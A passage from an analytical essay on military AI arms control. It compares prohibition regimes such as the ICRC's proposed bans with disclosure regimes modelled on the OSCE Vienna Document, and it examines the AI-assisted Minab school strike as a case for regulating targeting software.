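# Banning military AI or making it visible: which regime suits the states that value it most

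## What it means to ban military AI and what it means to make it visible

Military AI means the systems armed forces use that are built on machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It ranges from programs that sort satellite photographs to weapons that pick their own targets. States that fear each other's military AI can agree either to forbid some of it or to permit it and tell each other what they are doing. Both ideas come from arms control, a branch of diplomacy whose modern theory dates from around 1960.

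Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines arms control as agreements by which states control the research, development, production, fielding or use of certain weapons. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two of the field's founders, defined it more broadly in 1961, in a definition that Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) presents alongside others. They reasoned that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither side seeks, making the arms race cheaper and less risky, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. This definition does not require fewer weapons, and Schelling wrote in *The Future of Arms Control*, also in 1961, that the level of armament might not fall at all. A useful test, proposed by their contemporary Donald Brennan, is whether an agreement reduces the dangers of existing weapons policy by more than the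 new risk it creates. That risk can come from a ban that only one side keeps or a disclosure that shows an enemy where to strike.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, reserve the term "arms control" for restrictions. They treat confidence-building measures as a separate tool that lowers risk through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits. These measures, such as notifications, hotlines and data exchanges, make it less likely that one state misreads another. An agreement to disclose is therefore arms control in Schelling's usage but not in theirs. The difference is partly verbal, but it matters because most of what scholars know about when arms control succeeds comes from cases of restriction and may not apply to disclosure.

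### What an agreement forbids and what states must show

What an agreement forbids is separate from what it obliges states to show. A ban may not provide for inspectors, and states may have to disclose activities that an agreement permits. Past practice includes every combination of the two. The examples below draw on *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), an earlier and longer version of Lamberth and Scharre's argument from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

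| | States must show something | States need show nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden** | Chemical weapons: the Chemical Weapons Convention bans them and provides for inspections | Blinding lasers: a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans them, with no formal verification |
| **Permitted** | Space launches: the Outer Space Treaty has a provision for other states to observe them | Most military technology: states compete with no agreement of any kind |

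A prohibition regime is an agreement that forbids states from developing, holding or using a defined class of system, and it can sit anywhere in the top row. A permissive transparency regime allows defined military activities but requires states to declare, notify or explain them, which places it in the lower left cell. The name is a working label, and the usual terms in the literature are confidence-building measures or transparency measures.

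Real treaties don't always fit neatly into the table. The Outer Space Treaty belongs in two cells because it also forbids nuclear weapons in orbit. Its launch rule is weaker than CNAS's summary suggests, since it only requires states to consider requests to observe launches. The bans on land mines and cluster munitions have no inspectors, but their members must be open about destroying their stockpiles. Under the SALT agreements of the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear arms and watched each other with their own satellites. A treaty can therefore require a state to disclose much less than its rivals can observe.

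A declaration also differs from verification, which means checking through inspectors, sensors or intelligence that a state does what it promised. A government can file a false declaration, and a permissive regime may or may not give anyone the means to detect it. Openness is risky under both a ban and a permissive regime. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the transparency that reassures one side can also reveal the other side's weaknesses, which the first could exploit.

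### Why military AI is not one weapon

Military AI covers a range of systems, whereas chemical weapons and blinding lasers are fairly distinct objects. Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system only recommends targets or actions, and a human decides. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors have already built command software of this kind, which assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Intelligence analysts use AI to work through more imagery and data than people could read. Uncrewed ships and aircraft may steer themselves or be piloted remotely, so a drone is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, or even an example of AI.

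The most sensitive use of military AI is in nuclear command and control, the networks that carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. Fujimoto and Benz point to the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the services and use AI to organise and analyse the incoming information. One of the plan's aims is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. This shows how a tool for conventional war can end up close to nuclear decisions, though the plan is to link networks and is not evidence that software would decide on a launch.

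Governments disagree about what counts as military AI. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) summarises five regional consultations that the UN's disarmament research institute facilitated in 2025. States saw opportunities in combat support, intelligence, logistics, personnel management, peacekeeping and disaster relief. Some participants asked whether an army's use of ordinary cloud services or AI office tools counts as military AI. Several from Latin America said their armed forces mostly do non-combat work, such as building airports. A number of states in West Asia and the Middle East worried about AI and nuclear weapons, while African states focused on armed groups getting hold of the technology.

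CNAS compares a rule of "no AI" to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization", which no state could have kept or even interpreted. States of that era did regulate particular products of industry, including poison gas, submarines and expanding bullets, with mixed results. An agreement on military AI would likewise have to name an application. This also holds for an agreement that permits military AI but requires states to declare it, because a state cannot declare its systems until it knows which ones count. Civilian uses complicate the drafting further. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how states may want to curb a costly military competition in a technology without limiting the civilian uses they value.

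### Why states give up some weapons and keep others

Lamberth and Scharre explain the successes and failures of arms control by how desirable and how feasible it was. Desirability depends on how a government weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness. Military value is how much a state believes a weapon adds to its chances in war or its bargaining power, and it is highest when no other weapon can do the same thing. A weapon may count as horrible because it wounds in an especially cruel way, harms soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, gives states an incentive to strike first, or threatens the political order. They cite the papal bans on the crossbow as an example of the last.

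Feasibility is a matter of whether restraint can work once states want it, and it depends on four conditions:

- Clarity. States need to know exactly what the rule covers. "No gas" is easier to follow than a rule about when a submarine may sink a merchant ship, and complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.
- Ability to comply. Governments control their forces imperfectly. Germany and Britain both tried at first to avoid bombing cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed.
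- Verification. Each state needs some way to find out whether the others are complying, through inspectors or through its own intelligence.
- The number of states needed. Two superpowers could settle much of the Cold War's arms control between them. A technology that many countries possess needs many countries at the table.

Lamberth and Scharre give legal form little weight, because states have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings. States comply mostly because they fear that a rival will retaliate in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

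Lamberth and Scharre's main example is the contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, yet global nuclear disarmament remains out of reach, while most of the world has renounced chemical weapons and only pariah states occasionally use them. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the difference to military value, since nuclear weapons are uniquely effective politically. They conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are "not especially valuable".

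CNAS calls it an oversimplification to think that states can never ban a weapon with military value, and cites chemical weapons as a counterexample. The threat of gas alone forces soldiers into masks and protective suits, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot accurately. An army would gain some advantage from this, but most armies have done without gas. This evidence suggests that military value makes a ban less likely but still possible, particularly when the gain is modest, the weapon disgusts people and the enemy could retaliate.

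Even this weaker finding makes it hard to choose between the regimes. According to Lamberth and Scharre, many militaries regard AI as a "game-changing" technology, and governments will weigh a ban with that belief in mind, whether or not it is correct. The states whose military AI most worries their rivals are therefore likely to be the least willing to give it up, and a ban that leaves them out may achieve little. CNAS quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that a treaty can hardly count as successful if most of the world ratifies it but the states that make or use the weapon do not. A list of past bans cannot settle whether states are also unwilling to disclose a technology they value highly.

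The reasoning also risks being circular. If the only sign that a state values a weapon is its refusal to give it up, then "states keep the weapons they value" is true by definition. The claim is informative only if there is another way to observe how much a state values a weapon.

### How to tell that a state values military AI

Spending is the most obvious measure. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the US Department of War asked Congress for $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and another $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. Most of the increase would go to one little-known office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group, whose funding would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

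These sums overstate the commitment to AI. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the $53.6 billion includes $14.4 billion for countering drones, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under threat, and only $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy". The money has also only been requested, not appropriated. The summary of the defence bill in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* shows $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the committee's bill covers discretionary spending, while the administration sought mandatory funds for drones and AI (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

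A better indication may be what a military would give up. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if Congress failed to pass the extra money, the department would consider how many "exquisite" weapons to sacrifice for low-cost autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Michael was not announcing a decision, but established weapons have strong defenders, and officials do not lightly offer to cut their budgets.

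A second measure is doctrine, meaning what a military tells its own people about how it expects to fight. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" force, described military AI as a race and told the armed forces to build on their lead. For China, California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military* quotes American analysts who believe that Beijing expects the next revolution in warfare to be "intelligentized", with AI integrated throughout the joint force. Lamberth and Scharre warn that the rhetoric about AI may exceed the investment. Requests for proposals are firmer evidence than rhetoric, although they do not prove that anything works. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and found it seeking AI across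 all domains, including for decision support.

Battlefield use is harder to fake. A commander who relies on a system under fire has judged it worth the risk, and combat reveals whether it works. Use can also raise the value a state places on a system. Lamberth and Scharre expect military AI to become harder to regulate once armed forces have integrated it or fought with it. This can also happen in states that are not fighting. Pentagon analysts quoted by California Insider report that China is studying the Russia–Ukraine war for useful practices in AI and unmanned systems.

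The last sign that a state values military AI is its refusal to be bound. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the UN treaty forum that discusses autonomous weapons, and it decides by consensus. At a CCW conference in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters of a binding instrument. American and Russian opposition kept the meeting from agreeing on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Refusal is the weakest of the four measures, because a government may refuse because it values the weapon, doubts that others would comply, or dislikes the draft. Willingness to be bound is just as ambiguous, since a state with no autonomous weapons gives up little by renouncing them. Treating refusal as proof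 that a state values military AI would also be circular, because the question is whether states that value it will refuse.

States that score high on these measures can be in quite different positions. The United States describes itself as the leader, and an agreement could take away an advantage it already holds. The Pentagon, a rival's defence department, judges China to be the follower, still developing the concepts and capabilities that its doctrine calls for. A follower might welcome limits on the leader or a look at the leader's methods, but it might also fear that a freeze would leave it permanently behind. A state at war could lose soldiers or territory within weeks because of a restriction, and the Russia–Ukraine war put both of its parties in that position. A state can be in more than one position at once. The Congressional Research Service mentions a supplemental budget request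 for American military operations against Iran in fiscal year 2026, so the United States has also had to think about these weapons while fighting.

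## The case for prohibiting some military AI

Most governments campaigning for a ban are not among the leaders in military AI or close behind them. In September 2026 ministers and officials from Austria, Nigeria and Mexico met in New York to press for treaty negotiations. More than 70 states had signed joint statements that month saying they were ready to negotiate, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The institute, a think tank that favours a treaty, co-sponsored the meeting. Nigeria's defence minister, General Christopher Musa, told the meeting that the technology already exists and is becoming easier to obtain, so it will affect more than a few advanced states. He added that the rules would have to assure states that restraint would not harm their legitimate security interests.

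In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called for new rules on autonomous weapons, which they wanted states to finish negotiating by 2026. They described the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as a moral line that nobody should cross, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Guterres called again for a ban on "killer robots" in the summer of 2026.

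The ICRC, which promotes the laws of war and works with war victims, has made the most detailed proposal. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the proposal's main elements in *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*.

### What the Red Cross would forbid and what it would restrict

In May 2021 the ICRC proposed forbidding two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricting all the others. Its fullest statement of the proposal is *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The proposal covers all autonomous weapons, whether or not they use AI, including landmines and the guns on some warships that automatically shoot down incoming missiles.

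| Treatment | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain | Some swarms, and probably many weapons that use machine learning |
| Forbidden | Autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly | A drone that finds and attacks soldiers on its own |
| Restricted | All other autonomous weapons | A ship's automatic missile defences |
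| Outside the proposal | Software that only steers a weapon or advises a human | A program that recommends targets to a commander |

An autonomous weapon in the restricted group could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. It could not attack a house or lorry that soldiers were using. States would limit the weapon's operating time, area and number of attacks, and would use it only where no civilians are present. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise it and switch it off in time. Where this is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

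Armed forces already do much of what these restrictions would require. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against military objects, mostly away from civilians, and almost always under live supervision. The restrictions would therefore require little change from many armies today. They are meant to stop armies from relaxing these practices, which the ICRC believes has begun.

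The ban on unpredictable weapons could require states to give up much more, depending on how negotiators interpret it. The ICRC says weapons that incorporate machine learning are likely to be unpredictable. If states accepted that view, they would give up a large share of the autonomous weapons that the leading militaries want to build. The ICRC is most concerned about systems whose behaviour can change after activation, and a ban on those alone would leave far more weapons restricted rather than banned.

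The ICRC derives these limits from the existing law of war. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions before attacking. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when, or where. The commander must therefore judge in advance whether every strike it could make would be lawful, which is possible only if the weapon operates within tight limits. Strikes on people are especially hard to judge in advance because a soldier may surrender or be wounded moments before the weapon fires. The ICRC also considers it unethical for a machine to trigger an attack on a person, and better software would not remove that objection.

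Governments disagree about how many of these limits the law already imposes, and the ICRC wants a treaty partly to settle that disagreement. The ICRC mentions escalation as a danger, but it argues for a treaty mainly to protect people in war.

### Why supporters expect a ban to work

Even if some weapons are unacceptable, a treaty might not restrain anyone. The case for a ban also depends on three claims about how bans work:

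1. States obey simple bans better than rules that allow a weapon under certain conditions.
2. States give up a weapon more easily before their armies depend on it.
3. A ban attaches a stigma to a weapon, and the stigma reaches states that never sign.

If these claims are true, states should ban the worst autonomous weapons soon and in plain terms, even if some major powers stay out.

### Simple bans and conditional rules

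The failed limits on submarines were conditional. In the 1930s, the main naval powers accepted a rule that barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship until its crew and passengers were safe, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. But submarines had no room for captives and were vulnerable on the surface. Limits on bombing had a similar weakness. The Hague rules of 1907 forbade attacks on undefended towns, which left attackers to judge which towns were defended. CNAS found that states at first showed restraint with both weapons in wartime, then abandoned it when the practical difficulties became clear.

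CNAS counts the ban on blinding lasers among the clear bans, but it is less simple than that because it depends on a laser's intended use. When states added it to the CCW in October 1995, armies already relied on lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and these lasers could blind someone by accident.

*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes the negotiations from an ICRC lawyer's viewpoint. The ICRC had wanted to ban blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the device. The United States proposed to ban only lasers "specifically designed" to blind. French delegates took this to mean lasers with no other purpose, while the Americans meant to include lasers that had blinding as one function among several. The final text therefore covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

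Accidental blinding by other military lasers remains legal, although states must take feasible precautions against it. The protocol's wording also still allows armies to aim lasers at optical equipment, as Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* explains. Doswald-Beck saw a risk in this exception because a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person looking through them without damaging the binoculars. She argued that the exception could not excuse such an attack.

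CNAS judges that the ban on blinding lasers has worked remarkably well, so a ban can survive some vagueness about borderline cases. The comparison with submarines is only limited evidence that simple wording helps, because submarines and bombers were also much more useful in war than blinding lasers, and that may explain the difference in outcomes better than the wording does.

The ICRC's proposal contains both kinds of rule. The rule against using autonomous weapons on people is close to a simple ban. The limits on area, duration and the presence of civilians are conditions, and whether a user can predict a weapon's effects is a matter of degree. Engineers can build some of the conditions into the weapon, for example with a timer that disables it, which makes them easier to keep than a rule that a submarine captain had to apply under fire. States took this approach in 1907, when they agreed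 that certain sea mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them.

### Banning a weapon before armies depend on it

The ICRC considers preventive bans the most successful kind, citing the blinding-laser protocol and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which outlawed certain exploding bullets. It argues that full compliance was possible because armies had not yet fielded these weapons. Anti-personnel mines, by contrast, were already in wide use, and military powers have been reluctant to renounce them before their potential enemies do. The legal scholar Sean Watts, whose work CNAS summarises, also found that widely deployed weapons tend to be hard to regulate.

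The history of the laser ban suggests a campaign can also start too early. When Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring the use of lasers against people illegal in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, according to Doswald-Beck. By January 1995 at least 25 countries supported a protocol, and only the United States opposed one outright. Its delegate argued that the difficulties a protocol would cause for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit.

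In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could injure an enemy's eyes, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck believes these devices helped the campaign by ending governments' indifference. Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July. On 1 September the Pentagon announced it would support a ban on lasers designed to blind, but insisted that other lasers were vital to its forces. In October, during the conference, the army received orders to end its rifle-laser programme. China, which had not taken a position beforehand, also agreed to negotiate.

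The ban therefore came shortly before armies would have started to use the weapon, and it let them keep the lasers they valued. Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four states objected that this would require verification, which they had no time to negotiate. The final text forbids only use and transfer.

Acting early does not guarantee success either. In 1899, before the first aeroplane flew, states agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons and similar craft. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany and Russia did not join. The rule was simple and preventive, but it failed because major powers began to see a use for bombing from the air.

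It is partly too late to prohibit autonomous weapons before they are used. The ICRC calls their deployment "a fact of contemporary conflicts", and Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, writes that they cause casualties every day in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The case for a preventive ban is strongest for autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC finds that present systems are mostly aimed at objects, but it weakens as more armies start using them against soldiers.

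### Whether stigma reaches states that stay out

The American reversal on lasers is good evidence that public disapproval can change a powerful state's policy before any treaty binds it. The reversal happened in peacetime, in a country where campaigners could publish details of weapons programmes and legislators could question the defence secretary. Campaigners have fewer such opportunities in China or Russia.

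Fear can strengthen a stigma. Kritski and Almeida argue in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (2026) that arms control has often followed a public sense of extreme danger, as with nuclear and biological weapons. The ICRC appealed to fear in its campaign against blinding lasers. Its 1994 brochure showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, which gave readers an image of a harm that lasers had not yet caused.

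According to CNAS, stigma is less reliable in war, when armies hold back because they fear reprisal rather than disapproval. A government worried about its reputation may cancel a programme or refuse an export, but it may behave differently when it is losing territory.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues state in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that the treaty against cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, has done real damage to the reputations of countries that use them. They do not measure this damage, and they acknowledge that Russia and Ukraine, neither of which is a member, have both used the weapons openly.

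### How the Oslo Process left a consensus forum

The cluster-munitions treaty is also a model for getting around a veto. In November 2006 the members of the CCW failed to reach the consensus needed to start negotiating a ban. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo, where 46 pledged in February 2007 to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Governments met again in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, adopted a text in Dublin in May 2008 and opened it for signature in Oslo that December.

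Wan and colleagues identify four differences from the CCW:

- Governments committed themselves to a shared goal before negotiating, so they did not have to argue about whether to have a ban.
- They set a deadline of two years.
- They allowed voting, which meant that no single state could block the result.
- Civil society groups took part alongside governments.

Wan and colleagues count 111 signatories, not including the United States, Russia or China, and propose that concerned states repeat the procedure for autonomous weapons instead of waiting for consensus. This option matters more now that the CCW conference of November 2026 has ended without a mandate to negotiate. Wan and colleagues accept that such a treaty would not immediately bind the largest military powers, but they expect its standards to spread.

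The laser protocol shows what states might lose by negotiating outside the CCW. They negotiated the protocol inside it, and both countries known to have laser devices near production took part. Their participation led to a weaker text. In Vienna, a handful of the most concerned states worked out the key wording and presented it as the only compromise available, and many other governments said they would have preferred stricter rules. An Oslo-style process removes the need for such compromises, but it also removes the main reason for powerful states to take part.

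Blanchard objects to treating the choice as "ban or bust". Some policymakers fear that a modest agreement would waste the chance for a serious one. Others regard political declarations and guidance as steps towards binding law. The ICRC itself said in 2021 that common policy standards and good practice could complement a treaty.

### A treaty without the main producers

A treaty that the main producers reject may bind only states that would never have built the weapons. Supporters can reply that other states could become producers. Musa's point about access suggests that many more armed forces will soon be able to buy or assemble autonomous weapons, and a treaty could dissuade some of them from doing so. If it prohibited transfers, as the laser protocol does, it would also stop members from supplying others.

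This reply is more convincing about the spread of weapons than about rivalry between great powers. If fear of reprisal keeps armies within limits, each needs to know that the others will return its restraint. A treaty among other countries gives Washington, Beijing and Moscow no such assurance about one another. According to the ICRC, military powers hesitated to give up landmines while potential enemies kept theirs. If the states that value military AI most stayed outside a treaty, it could restrain them only through stigma, which is weakest in war.

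### Targeting software and the school in Minab

A ban on autonomous weapons would also leave out decision-support systems, which already influence who is killed. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. Senior US officials said the military relied on it to identify priority targets in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

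On the first day of that campaign, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian authorities reported 168 deaths. As of late October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its own investigation.

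AI's role is less certain than some accounts suggest. Citing a Military Times investigation, Wan and colleagues write that Maven had processed old data that classified the school as a military compound. The newspaper's article, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), also appeared in Air Force Times. It reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target, which does not establish that it had.

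Other reporting points first to human error. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who compile target lists in advance, and who had missed changes visible in satellite images. One analyst did notice the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

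In October Bloomberg published a fuller account, which EconoTimes summarises. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and some staff trusted the recommendations too much. The software had also cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike.

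These accounts agree that the military's information was out of date, but they differ on how the school became a target. The claim that Maven recommended it rests on anonymous sources. Albergotti's sources thought the school had probably been on a list that the military had built up over decades. Both could be true if Maven drew on that list. There is no public finding on whether people working without Maven would have caught the mistake.

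None of these accounts describes an autonomous weapon choosing the school, so the ICRC's prohibitions would not have applied, although the existing law on attacking civilians did apply. The Future of Life Institute still cites "accidental school strikes" among its reasons for urgent treaty talks on autonomous weapons. The Minab strike is a reason to regulate military AI, but it does little to support such a treaty.

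*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports a similar, earlier case in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during a 2019 American raid in Syria. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two farm labourers and maimed a third, according to the survivor. The US military rejected this account.

Extending a ban to software that recommends targets would remove much of the simplicity its supporters count on. Analysts use the same programs to sort intelligence and plan supplies, and an inspector would struggle to tell when a ranked list becomes a decision. But if the treaty covers only autonomous weapons, an army can avoid its restrictions by having a person approve each recommendation, however briefly. Albergotti reports that the more immediate worry is that human reviewers may not keep up with the targets AI already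 compiles, and may approve them without enough time to check for civilians.

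## The case for permitting military AI and requiring disclosure

A disclosure agreement could cover targeting software more easily than a ban could. Negotiators would still have to define which programs count, but a government loses less by declaring a program than by giving it up, so it has less reason to fight over the definition. Outsiders also know little about this software. In *Trust by Design*, Marijan (2025) points out that most public knowledge of the AI that helped Israel choose targets in Gaza comes from journalists. Operators reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, but Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so outsiders cannot tell how typical this was. Marijan wants states to tell each other how they train operators and limit autonomy, and how quickly their operators decide.

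Supporters of disclosure argue mainly that states will not give up the military AI they value, but that they share an interest in avoiding an accidental war.

### Why rivals would tell each other anything

Recent fighting supports the first claim. Drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, but they depend on a continuous link to a human operator. An enemy can jam that link, so a drone that can operate without it is more valuable. Thomas Shugart, in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), expects the United States and China to attack each other's communications in any war, which means both will want weapons that can operate without them. He predicts that both countries would abandon any self-imposed limits in large-scale combat, and he advises governments to pursue confidence-building measures rather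 than a ban.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre explain the second claim in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). After the Cuban Missile Crisis, American and Soviet leaders accepted that they might one day fight, but neither wanted an accident or misunderstanding to start a nuclear war. They agreed to set up a hotline in 1963 and later added other measures, but the danger remained. In 1983 Soviet forces went on alert because they thought a large NATO exercise might be cover for a nuclear strike, according to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

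Horowitz and Scharre describe several ways AI could cause more mistakes of this kind. A navy may lose contact with an autonomous vessel and be unable to recall it after leaders agree to a ceasefire. A rival that sees the vessel open fire cannot tell whether anyone meant it to. Governments that fear falling behind may cut their testing short. Horowitz and Scharre also wrote that machines, unlike sailors, could not follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". That point is now dated because newer AI models interpret loose instructions much better, but an onlooker still cannot see how a machine has interpreted them.

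*AI and International Security*, by Ioana Puscas of the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes a similar chain of events. It separates faults in the technology from dangers to international security. The faults include malfunctions, hostile tampering and operators who trust a system too much or too little. Any of them can lead a government to misjudge a rival, and the misjudgement can lead to escalation.

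Few major wars have grown out of a clash between ships or aircraft, as Shugart concedes, but he thinks the risk between the United States and China is higher than history suggests. Their forces would probably meet in waters that China regards as its own, so each side would blame the other. Both would also gain a great deal by firing first in a missile war at sea. The case for disclosure therefore depends on an event that is unlikely but would do enormous damage.

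Supporters can accept the risk that a rival will lie, because a state that declares a weapon still has it and so would lose less from the deception than a disarmed state would. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) adds that such measures require little trust, do not need approval from the US Congress and allow a government to withdraw in protest. Being able to leave easily makes it easier to join, but it also means that a rival cannot rely on the measures for long.

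*How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) recommended these measures to an incoming American president. Horowitz and Scharre were more tentative. They presented their measures as preliminary ideas for study and left open whether arms control might also be worthwhile.

### What the Vienna Document requires

The best existing model for such a regime is the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*. The OSCE has 57 participating states, including the United States, Russia and nearly all of Europe. The first version of the document dates from 1990, and the states have updated it four times since. It is politically binding, meaning that governments have promised to follow it without signing a treaty. It sets no ceilings on weapons. A separate 1990 treaty set ceilings for the main types of conventional equipment in Europe.

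Under the Vienna Document, each state must:

- give the others detailed information about its armed forces every year, along with its defence plans and budgets;
- notify them before any military activity that involves at least 9,000 troops, and allow observers if it involves at least 13,000;
- accept inspections on its territory to check what it has declared;
- demonstrate new types of major weapon to the other states when it deploys them;
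- answer questions about unusual military activities and dangerous incidents.

The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) gives the troop thresholds and reports a proposal to lower them. A secure network lets the governments exchange information and clear up suspicions quickly. According to the OSCE, the document also provides for states to reassess and reissue it at least every five years.

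Reissuing the Vienna Document requires agreement. Russia has blocked updates since 2016 and stopped taking part in the information exchanges in 2022, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025).

### How Miotto would extend it to AI

The Vienna Document does not mention military AI. Nicolò Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, doubts that states will amend it soon. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he therefore proposes that OSCE states voluntarily apply parts of the document to AI and that states elsewhere copy them.

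He mainly proposes that states disclose their hardware but not their software. Suppose a state sends a drone that navigates by AI to patrol its border. Its neighbour will want to know why the drone is there and whether the state's intentions have changed, and may care less about how well the software works. The state can answer these questions without disclosing its code. States are unlikely to disclose their code anyway, and experts are unsure how to test such software reliably even with full access.

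Miotto would add AI to four existing procedures. In the yearly exchange of defence plans, states would report AI budgets, research, new equipment and any doctrine that relies on AI. Senior officers would discuss these reports at the OSCE's seminars on military doctrine. After an accident, the state responsible would explain it through an established point of contact, and governments would keep a shared record of where each accident happened, the type of system involved and what went wrong. A state that deployed a new AI-equipped weapon would demonstrate it to the others. For instance, it could show an armoured vehicle finding its own route but keep the software and training data secret.

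Miotto leaves foreign observers at military activities out of his proposal because he expects states to find them too intrusive. He bases this partly on cyber security, where rival states seem willing to exchange doctrines but not to watch each other's exercises. OSCE states adopted 16 voluntary cyber measures between 2013 and 2016, which shows that they can extend this kind of exchange to software-based forces. The proposal also has two large gaps, warships and nuclear command systems, because it covers only equipment that the Vienna Document already lists, such as tanks and combat aircraft.

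### How a full disclosure regime would work

A complete regime would need to go further than Miotto does. The Vienna Document and the various proposals for AI together suggest seven steps:

1. A list of permitted activities. States first agree on what the regime covers, such as patrols by armed uncrewed vessels or the use of targeting software. Old definitions may not fit. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, a funder's account of a CNAS workshop, notes that existing US–Chinese understandings seem to leave uncrewed craft out of their definition of a military vessel.
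2. An annual declaration. Marijan suggests an international registry, perhaps under the UN, where each state reports its doctrine, the types of AI system it is developing or using, its safety measures and any accidents or near misses.
3. Advance notice. States tell each other about major tests, exercises and deployments. A threshold of 9,000 troops would miss an exercise in which 200 people control 1,000 drones, so the rule would have to count machines as well as soldiers.
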